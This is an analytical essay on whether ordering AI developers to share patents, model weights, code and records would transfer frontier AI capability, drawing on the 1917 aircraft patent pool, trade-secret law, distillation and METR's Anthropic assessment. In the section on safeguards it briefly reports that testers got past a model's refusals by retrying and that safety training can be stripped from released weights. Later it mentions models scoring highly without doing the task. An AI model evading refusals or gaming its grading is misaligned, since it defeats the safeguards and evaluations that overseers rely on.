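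Apple's July 2026 suit against OpenAI and two former employees also centers on files. Apple alleges that one of the former employees kept a company laptop and used a login bug to download dozens of confidential hardware documents, according to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft of trade secrets* (2026).

Trade-secret law gives an employer much less control over what a departing engineer remembers. Some American states let an employer argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, rejects that argument. Since 1872 it has also refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, which forbid an employee to join a rival, and a law in force since 2024 extends the ban to clauses signed in other states. Confidentiality agreements remain valid, but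 an engineer can leave for a rival and start work the next day.

The United States has no national ban on non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule against them in 2024, but a Texas court struck it down, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. Britain also allows non-competes if they are reasonable. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that some of Google DeepMind's staff in London had clauses that barred them from working for rivals for up to a year.

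### Does anyone own the weights?

Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* argues that a frontier model's weights and the private methods that produced them "comfortably satisfy" the American legal test for a trade secret. This is a law firm's opinion, but it seems right for weights kept on a developer's own guarded servers. It would not apply to weights posted online for anyone to download. American courts can treat trade secrets as property, which affects what a state would owe for taking them.

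Copyright is more doubtful. It protects the code that trains and runs a model, because people wrote it. American copyright requires a human author, however, and an automated process sets the numbers in a weights file. A developer could reply that its staff chose the data and the design, but choosing the inputs to a calculation is not obviously the same as writing its result. No American court seems to have settled the point. (The recent copyright suits over weights mostly ask whether they contain copies of other people's books, songs or pictures.)

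The uncertainty over whether copyright covers model weights would matter most after a leak. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers. Meta sent copyright takedown notices. If copyright does not cover weights, a developer can still pursue the thief and anyone who knew of the theft, but it may have little claim against people who later download the public file.

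### What would a patent-only pool contain?

Suppose a government persuaded the leading American and Chinese developers to sign the 1917 agreement with "AI" in place of "aircraft" and without the clause on plans and specifications. Each member could use the others' present and future patents. The pool would include Google's patents on the transformer, dropout, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It would also include OpenAI's few patents and a great many from Tencent and Baidu.

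| What a developer uses to build a model | Main protection today | In the pool? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic network designs | Patents, but published and widely used | Yes |
| Some product features | Patents | Yes |
| Selection and mixture of training data | Secrecy | No |
| Training settings and order of steps | Secrecy | Mostly no |
| Training code | Secrecy and copyright | No |
| Records of failed experiments | Secrecy | No |
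| Weights | Secrecy, perhaps copyright | No |
| Staff's judgement | Confidentiality agreements, pay | No |

A member would gain very little from the first two rows, because every frontier developer already uses transformers and Google does not charge for them. The 1917 pool charged royalties, but it spared manufacturers the much larger fees Wright-Martin had been demanding. If an AI pool copied those royalties, its members would start paying Google for something they now use free.

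The duty to share future patents might lead AI developers to disclose less. A developer that had to license every new patent to its competitors could stop applying for them, and the public would lose the descriptions that patents contain. Aircraft makers could keep their methods secret less easily, because a rival could buy one of their aeroplanes and measure it.

A defender of the patent pool could reply that secrecy may not last. More companies learn the same methods as engineers change jobs and open models improve, but a patent still works when everybody knows the method it covers. If the monthly chance that rivals learn the three-year method in the earlier example rises from 5 per cent to 20 per cent, the value of secrecy falls from $168 million to $50 million. Applying for a patent is then worth $55 million if copying is hard to detect and $79 million if it is easy to detect, so patenting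 is worth more than secrecy in both cases unless legal fees use up the difference.

Copying may also become easier to detect, since a company that publishes its model's weights reveals the network's design to patent owners. Phone makers fought their largest patent battles in the 2010s, after touchscreen phones became common. Google's transformer patents could run until about 2038, and a developer losing customers might see licence fees as a good source of income. A patent pool formed before then would transfer almost no know-how, but it could prevent a dispute like the one among the aircraft makers.

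## What would someone who received a frontier model's weights be able to do?

A pool that shared only patents would leave out model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. A government could separately order a developer to hand over the weights. With enough suitable chips, the recipient could probably have the model running within days, but it would not know how to build the next model.

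The closest thing to weights in the 1917 pool was the set of plans that a company supplied when a rival built its aircraft. A car maker with the plans still had to build every aircraft, but a copy of the weights is already the finished model. The weights are also quick to copy. A model with a trillion weights (also called parameters), stored at one byte each, fills about one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send in a little over two hours.

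An engineer could look at an aircraft drawing, see what each part was for and improve it. Nobody can understand a model's weights this fully. Researchers can trace how a model does some particular things, but even its makers can't work out the rest from a trillion numbers. This makes weights an odd kind of codified knowledge. A company can easily be ordered to hand them over because they are completely recorded, but nobody can learn how to make them by reading them.

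### What does it take to run the model?

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, and other companies' attempts to run it show what a recipient would need. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, mostly stored at half a byte each. According to Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026), the download is 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to serve customers.

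A recipient could run a single copy of Kimi K3 on 32 chips or fewer. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or at least sixteen of the earlier B200. The day after K3's release, the cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 older H100 chips, at $64 an hour for the set. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. At that price, a year of continuous use would cost about $560,000, which a medium-sized company could afford.

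The software took more work. K3's design differs from that of most language models, so vLLM's programmers had to change how their program stores text that a model has already processed. They began before the release, and Moonshot published fast code for one part of the model. Each message to K3 must also have special markers in an exact sequence, which a separate program has to assemble. Despite this preparation, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes running into a memory bug in vLLM's version and having to use a different program.

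A reluctant developer could comply with an order for "the weights" by delivering only the weights file. A capable team could probably reconstruct the missing serving code, but it would be much easier to order the developer to supply it too, since it is also recorded.

The recipient would also have to build its own safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring users, filtering requests and banning people all depend on controlling access to the model. A model's training to refuse harmful requests does come with the weights, but whoever holds them can often undo it easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the institute's testers got past the refusal by trying a few more times.

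One model's weights may also perform worse than the commercial product that uses them. The product can include search and other tools that the recipient would have to replace. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the published benchmark scores of two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol, are for deployed systems with fallbacks.

### Could the recipient improve the model?

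A recipient can change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, or training it further on new examples. This doesn't require the original training data, and the gains can be large. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3, built on the same base model as June's GLM-5.2. The company said that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026), the later stages of training that turn a base model into a useful product. But Z.ai already had its own methods, staff and data for post-training, and a recipient without them would probably gain much less.

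Outsiders have built useful things from open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The company Inferact trained a small helper for the open-weight model K3 that guesses the next few tokens (words or parts of words) for K3 to check, which raised the speed for a single user from 118 tokens a second to 370. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight models* that it used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 per attack, before users had received the update.

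The recipient can also distil the model into a smaller one. DeepSeek did this with R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, by training Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the results on AIME, a mathematics contest, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

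| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model kept most of R1's ability, although R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. The smallest scored little better on GPQA than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A company with the weights can distil a model more effectively than an ordinary customer can, because nobody can cut off its access and it can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token.

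None of this would let the recipient repeat the original training run, which would require the training data, the code and settings, and the order of the steps. Open-weight developers rarely share all of these. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Building a better model from scratch is harder still, because most of the cost is in finding out what works. Epoch AI reports that AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which could study other companies' open models, spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. Weights contain the result of the successful experiments but no record of the failed ones. A recipient could use the model to help with the research but would still need chips to run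 the experiments.

### What happened after DeepSeek released R1?

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model. It also published a paper on its method, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek did not release its training data or code, so outside researchers set out to recreate them.

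In a project called TinyZero, a team at the University of California, Berkeley got a small model to learn similar reasoning on a number puzzle for less than $30 of computing. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a larger project called Open-R1. By May 2025 it had finished the first of three planned stages, in which a model trained on 350,000 worked solutions generated by R1 matched one of DeepSeek's small distilled models. The other two stages were to reproduce the reinforcement learning.

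Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied DeepSeek's published method to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their first attempt scored 30 on AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47 for the same starting model. They found four changes that raised the score to 50, and published them with their code and data in March 2025 under the name DAPO.

R1's weights were very useful for imitating its answers, as in Open-R1's first stage. Researchers who wanted to reproduce the training method relied on the paper, which left out enough that the ByteDance team initially fell 17 points short. The team closed that gap within two months, apparently without DeepSeek's help, whereas none of the laser builders Collins interviewed had succeeded from written sources alone. The ByteDance team already knew how to train large models and could test each idea on its own computers. But none of these three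 projects trained a model anywhere near R1's size, so they don't show that an outsider could have reproduced R1 itself.

DeepSeek's R1 may have mattered more for its influence on other companies than for its direct use. Epoch AI reports that several Chinese developers began releasing their models' weights after R1, and that Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) goes further and claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. It describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, as capable of much of the programming work that customers pay Anthropic for.

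### How far behind are open-weight models?

Analysts usually measure the gap by how long ago a closed model first matched today's best open one. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does this with an index of general ability. Epoch AI has its own index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version for computer security. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests individual models, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports one of its results.

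| Source | Ability | Open model | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders since January | 4 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Digital Watch | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| AISI | Computer security | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
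| Barry, October 2026 | Computer security | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The estimates do not show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in computer security had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025, but Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The true gaps may be larger than these estimates because open-model developers often use distillation, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models can do better on benchmarks than in general use.

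These figures show how quickly other developers can build an equally good model, mostly without the leader's weights. American companies could download the weights of the leading Chinese models, yet the best American open model was still about three months behind the best Chinese one in December 2026. This suggests that weights alone don't let a company match the developer they came from. The evidence is weak, because Amazon may have had legal or security reasons not to build on a Chinese model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only four weeks before Ergo.

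### Can rivals get the same thing by distillation?

A company can distil a model without having its weights, by sending it questions and training on the answers. This transfers some of the model's abilities without the developer's consent. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, using proxies to get around geographic restrictions and spreading their requests over many providers to avoid detection. They called distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy and "not merely a supplement".

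China dismissed the accusation, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). At talks in July, its officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

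Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch AI's analysis from April 2026 falls between the two. It estimates that distillation might let a company match broad frontier abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not enough to make up for the roughly tenfold disadvantage many Chinese developers face. The evidence is thin, and the savings vary enormously between benchmarks. Companies also usually need to do their own reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

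Suppose a developer has a tenth of its rival's computing power, and distillation makes that power four times as effective. To catch up, the developer still has to make up a factor of 2.5 through better engineering or more chips. If it did, distillation would be the main reason it caught up, as the American official believes, but would not have been enough on its own.

An order to share weights would give companies that already distil successfully the complete model instead of a partial imitation, and the developer could no longer block them. A university or small company that has never run a distillation campaign would gain much more, if it could pay for the chips.

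### How fast would seized weights lose value?

A frontier model's weights are useful to a competitor until it can get an equally good model some other way. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro passed that score 103 days later, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed it after 256 days. These intervals are approximate because the scores have wide margins of error.

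The usual measure of the gap would have underestimated how long GPT-5's weights stayed ahead of open models. By that measure, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind, because Gemini 3 Pro had reached its score about five months before K2.6 came out. But K2.6 was also the first open model in Epoch AI's figures to pass GPT-5, which was older and weaker than Gemini 3 Pro. Today's gap of three or four months on general tests may therefore understate how long a newly released model would stay ahead of open ones. Four to eight months seems a reasonable guess.

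Suppose the weights are worth $10 million a month to a recipient until a free model catches up, and nothing after that. The table shows how much of that value is left if the order takes time to carry out.

| Delay before the recipient gets the weights | Free equivalent after 4 months | Free equivalent after 8 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $40 million | $80 million |
| 3 months | $10 million | $50 million |
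| 6 months | $0 | $20 million |

In 1917, six months passed between the military's request for a solution and agreement on a patent pool. That delay hardly mattered for a Wright patent with almost six years left to run, but a set of weights could lose most or all of its competitive value in a similar period.

Falling prices also make old weights less useful. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of security tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task at list price, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. A recipient of Claude's weights would pay for computing instead of Anthropic's list price, so switching to the newer model would save it less than these differences, and perhaps nothing. But if newer models need much less computing for the same work, the recipient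 will eventually be better off using one of them instead of the weights it was given.

A model's weights keep some value as newer models appear, because a model that can do a job today will still be able to do it next year. A public agency that wants to process documents on its own computers has little reason to care that somebody else has a better model. Developers seem to think old weights are worth protecting. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) reports that the leading companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. It proposes protecting them from antitrust law if they release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule.

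A government would also have to decide which model to ask for, because developers hold stronger models than they release. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the published scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI's list includes a Google DeepMind system for mathematicians that the company had not released. If an order covered only the latest public model, the developer could hand over a model it had already surpassed.

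In June 2026, a US Commerce Department directive required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Naming models in an order to share weights would likewise make it clear what the developer has to hand over, but would leave out their successors and any model that officials haven't heard of. An order for the most capable model a developer has trained would cover those too, but officials would need enough access to the company to check which model that was. They would also have to specify whether they wanted the finished model, the base model or both, since a recipient with its own post-training methods might prefer to start from the base.

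## How much of the know-how stays with people, and is AI changing that?

A company that received another developer's weights would have a finished model, but to build a better one it would still need people who know how to run a large training project. Some of what those people know is already in the developer's files. AI systems are starting to do some of the work that depends on the rest. This weakens the comparison with 1917, because AI systems, unlike aircraft engineers, can be copied.

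### What do the people who train a model know how to do?

Staff start by collecting text and code, removing duplicates and junk, and deciding how much of each kind to use. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports a mixture of about 50 per cent general knowledge, 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in other languages. Meta first tested mixtures on small models. The percentages are easy to copy, but they are of little use without the code that sorted and filtered the text.

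A large training run is too expensive to repeat, so staff also use small models to predict how it will go. They track the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The part of the loss above some minimum usually shrinks by a similar proportion each time the computing power rises tenfold. Suppose the minimum is 1.5, a small run ends at 2.5, and the excess shrinks by 15 per cent with each tenfold increase. A run with 10,000 times the computing power should then end at 1.5 + 0.85⁴, or about 2.02. If the excess shrinks by 13 per cent instead, the run will end at about 2.07. A team that sees 2.07 can't determine from the formula whether its forecast was slightly wrong or its code has a fault, so it has to decide by other means.

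During the run, the loss may suddenly climb and stay high. Staff then return to an earlier saved copy of the model, change a setting and try again. They also have to keep thousands of chips working together, because one broken chip can stop the run.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, needs tasks and an automatic way to grade them. The tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard. In a common method, the model tries each task several times and learns from the differences between its good and bad attempts. If it has a 50 per cent chance of success, eight attempts will almost always include both successes and failures. If its chance is 1 per cent, all eight will fail 92 per cent of the time, and the model will learn nothing from them. The ByteDance team made four changes to DeepSeek's published method, one of which was to skip such tasks. Designers also have to notice when a model gets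 high marks without doing the task.

Throughout the project, senior researchers decide which ideas to drop. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and no company has enough chips to test every idea at full size.

Most of these steps leave records, but the records probably omit some of the reasoning.

| Step | What staff leave on file | What is probably missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
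| Choosing data | Mixtures, filters, code | Why they distrusted a source |
| Predicting large runs | Small runs and fitted curves | How far to trust a curve |
| Diagnosing instability | Loss curves, saved copies, changed settings | Causes they considered and ruled out |
| Handling hardware failures | Automatic logs, recovery software | Very little |
| Designing tasks | Tasks, graders, scores | Why they abandoned a task |
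| Dropping ideas | Results of experiments | Ideas they rejected without a test |

### How much have developers already written down?

In 2022, Meta published an unusually full record of how it trained OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3. The logbook has more than a hundred pages of notes by the engineers on duty. Training ran on 992 chips, and hardware failures forced the engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times in two months. They also worked out a rule for choosing which saved copy of the model to go back to after the loss climbed. The rule uses two warning signs that tended to appear at the same time as the climb, and a new engineer could read it in a minute.

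When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, software was already doing much of this work. Over 54 days, on up to 16,384 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and attributed roughly 78 per cent to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times. The two reports' intervention counts aren't quite comparable, but the difference is large. A company that received Meta's recovery software would receive most of this skill with it.

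Some of the skill of keeping a training run stable has also become public. In July 2025 Moonshot said it had trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss, and it published the technique it credited for this.

Finding an unfamiliar fault is harder to reduce to a procedure. Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a training run that the company restarted after a trillion tokens. The loss had looked normal, but the model was scoring worse than an older, smaller one had at the same stage. The team checked everything that had changed between the two and found that groups of chips were starting from identical random numbers instead of different ones. Anyone can now avoid that bug, but the team found it only because they knew roughly what the scores should have been.

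OpenAI staff told a similar story about GPT-4.5 in a recorded conversation with their chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2025. The training run had several faults that seemed separate, and the team voted on the most likely cause. The actual cause was the candidate with the fewest votes, a rare error in how a widely used free program added numbers. Experienced people can therefore guess badly, and part of the team's skill was to keep looking.

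Altman also asked how small a team could train GPT-4 again from scratch. The answer was perhaps five to ten people, whereas GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds. By then, much of what had once needed a large staff was in OpenAI's code. One researcher added that knowing somebody else has done a thing makes it much easier to do. But those five to ten people would be OpenAI's own staff, who knew the code, so outsiders with the same files would probably need more people or more time.

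### What happens when the people move?

Companies pay heavily for experienced staff, which suggests that files and chips are not enough to build a competitive model. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, even though few companies had more chips than Meta. That June, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. It then hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, some of them reportedly for more than $100 million each. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4, became the laboratory's chief scientist.

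The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 52 on a general index, where Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic ranked higher.

Meta was buying chips at the same time. Its capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, so the higher score alone can't show what the new staff contributed. Meta's claim that its new methods could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power is better evidence, because extra chips can't explain that.

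General progress in the field explains some of the tenfold gain. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 over the year between the two models. Dividing ten by 2.8 leaves a factor of about 3.5 for everything specific to Meta. That includes the new staff, but also the staff who stayed, whatever Meta copied from open models, and any waste in Llama 4 that made it easy to beat. The tenfold figure also comes from Meta itself.

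Start-ups make it easier to separate the effect of know-how from that of money, because they have much less money. Arthur Mensch of Google DeepMind and two researchers who had worked on Meta's first Llama model founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. The company raised €105 million in June, and in September it released a seven-billion-parameter model that beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in Mistral's own tests. Meta had far more money and chips, so Mistral's advantage must have been in what its staff knew or how they chose to use it. But the model was small, and a start-up could not have paid for a frontier model on that budget.

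Such successes are also easier to remember than less successful cases. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, raised about $2 billion. Its first product helped customers fine-tune other companies' open models. This shows that famous staff and money don't always produce a frontier model quickly, although the product was a commercial choice and the staff may have been able to train their own model.

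DeepSeek is evidence that a company can do without a rival's former employees. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. They could learn from published research and, if the American agencies are right, from the outputs of American models. Hiring experienced people seems to save a company time, perhaps a year or more, but a capable team can also acquire the skill in other ways.

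### Could an AI system carry the know-how instead?

The comparison with aircraft assumes that working skill stays in people's heads. Curtiss could hand over its plans, but not a copy of its best foreman's skill. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers and does part of the research, which changes in two ways where the skill is held.

First, people who work with AI have to write down what they want. An engineer who once fixed a fault alone may now describe the symptoms to a model, reject its first two suggestions and explain why. The company can keep the whole exchange. A government could order it to hand over these transcripts along with the code and logs, and another AI system could read them all, even though there would be too many for any person to read.

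In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can extract unspoken knowledge from records of this kind. They gave GPT-4o conversations in which children made arithmetic mistakes, with replies from novice and expert tutors, and asked it to work out the steps the experts followed. In the main experiment, people who had never taught mathematics received either the model's steps, guidance that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors, or no guidance, and then wrote their own replies to pupils. Each group had 85 to 99 people.

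The steps GPT-4o inferred from the conversations closed more of the gap between novices and experts than the experts' own account did. They also helped GPT-4o write better replies. The improvement seems to have come from how the experts spoke to the children, which the experts had apparently not thought to mention.

Tutoring is very different from training a frontier model. A tutor's reply is a sentence or two, and the conversation contains almost everything the tutor saw. GPT-4o also did the main scoring, although experienced tutors checked a sample. In the laser laboratories that Collins studied, nobody had written down the property of the transformer that mattered, so nobody could have learned it from the records. AI developers log far more, and a model might spot a pattern that their staff had missed, but only in what somebody had measured.

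Second, the skill may end up in the AI model's weights. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that search for mathematical proofs. A separate program checks every finished proof, but the system's ability to choose promising steps is in its trained weights, and nobody can state it as a set of rules. Chuma and colleagues conclude that the tacit part of the work has moved into the machine rather than disappeared. Much of their paper promotes a computer memory they designed, but this point doesn't depend on it.

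If they are right, tacit knowledge no longer has to be hard to transfer. A model that had learned to diagnose a failing training run could not explain everything it did, any more than a bomb designer could, but somebody could copy it in a few hours and a recipient could run a thousand copies. A developer that trained a model on its own code and research discussions might unintentionally put part of its training recipe into the weights.

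People may also lose skill as models gain it. Chuma and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without AI. If this happens at AI developers, bringing over the original engineers will become less valuable, and access to the model they used will become more valuable.

### What did METR find at Anthropic?

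The best public evidence on how far this has gone comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

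METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, the estimate was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

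Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the effect on researchers must be larger than a doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because companies use more computing power and find better methods. If methods had supplied 60 per cent of the old rate of progress and computing power the other 40, doubling the total without extra chips would require methods to supply 160 per cent of the old rate, or 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

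Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each, so making progress two to three times faster with the same chips takes four to nine times as much work. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that the work must rise tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold.

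The same model gives an idea of what a recipient could do with Anthropic's weights. Suppose its researchers, using the same AI, got a quarter as much done as Anthropic's. If they had as many chips for experiments as Anthropic, they would find better methods half as fast. Researchers as good as Anthropic's but with a quarter of the chips would also go half as fast. Receiving the weights would therefore not make up for a shortage of chips, especially as the AI itself needs chips when it works as a researcher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who suggests that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do.

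The speed-up doesn't show that staff have become unnecessary. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers had seen "signs of life". A tool that makes an expert ten times faster might do much less for someone who doesn't know what to ask of it.

Faster coding could also leave other parts of the work as slow as before. In the discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, one commenter pointed out that if half of the work isn't coding and can't be sped up, even instant coding would at most double output. Another commenter, who works on products, said their team could now test many more ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

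### What did the redactions protect?

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was trying to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists the kinds of evidence METR could not describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

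This counts against the view that know-how cannot be passed on in writing. METR's staff were visitors and had been there for less than three months. If parts of what they wrote could have helped a rival, then outsiders can write down some valuable know-how in a form that a competent competitor can use. The OpenAI researcher's remark about knowing that something is possible suggests how this could help. A rival that learned which of its own problems Anthropic had already solved, and how much each solution had helped, could stop wasting chips on the others.

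Anthropic had reasons to be cautious whether or not the information was very useful. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had little to gain by publishing a page of figures that competitors might learn from. Estimates of progress would also show rivals where to look, though not how to do the work.

METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure about it, even though they had produced the data and could ask each other questions. Someone who received the same files under a government order would start with less context.

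### Can models judge which ideas to pursue?

Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described GPT-6 Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted. An intern can do a lot of research, but someone else usually chooses the project.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can make that choice in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The study kept only the judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about, which left 92 pairs of proposals in which one was preferred to the other. The paper estimates that another experienced researcher would agree with 77 per cent of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 per cent.

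A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between about 40 and 60 per cent, so Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from guessing. But the test shows fairly clearly that models agree with experienced researchers less often than those researchers agree with one another.

That might not mean the models have worse judgement. Nobody carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which did better, so a model that disagreed with the researchers for good reasons would lose marks. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the model had made a proper effort. By the reader's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and could not search the web.

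Judging ways to make models more capable may be easier to learn than judging safety proposals, because a company can run an experiment and measure the result. A developer's records would contain thousands of ideas and their outcomes, including unpublished failures, and a model could be trained to predict those outcomes. Its predictions might not hold for new kinds of ideas or for much larger models. Senior researchers face the same uncertainty when they judge an idea from the results of small training runs.

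For now, the people who choose the experiments probably still matter more than those who write the code. If an order required companies to share only files, the recipient would be weakest at choosing experiments.

### How could anyone tell whether the original staff were still needed?

A direct test would be to give an outside team a developer's weights, code, experiment records and transcripts, along with enough chips, but no contact with the developer's staff. The team should already know how to train models, since beginners would fail for other reasons. A second team of similar ability would get only the weights, and both teams would try to build the next model.

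Suppose the original staff would need 100 units of computing power to reach a certain score, including all their experiments. If the team with only the weights needed 300 and the team with the records needed 120, the records would have closed nine-tenths of the gap. If the team with the records needed 280 instead, most of the missing knowledge would be in people, and a government would have to bring in the staff.

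Nobody is likely to pay for that at full scale, but parts of it are cheap. An evaluator could plant a fault in a small training run and time how long the outside team took to find it with and without the original logs. The evaluator could also give the team a developer's records up to a certain date and ask which of the next fifty experiments had worked. The developer's staff could answer the same questions about a project they had not worked on, and so could a model working alone. If the outsiders or the model did as well as the staff, the records would contain most of the judgement that matters.

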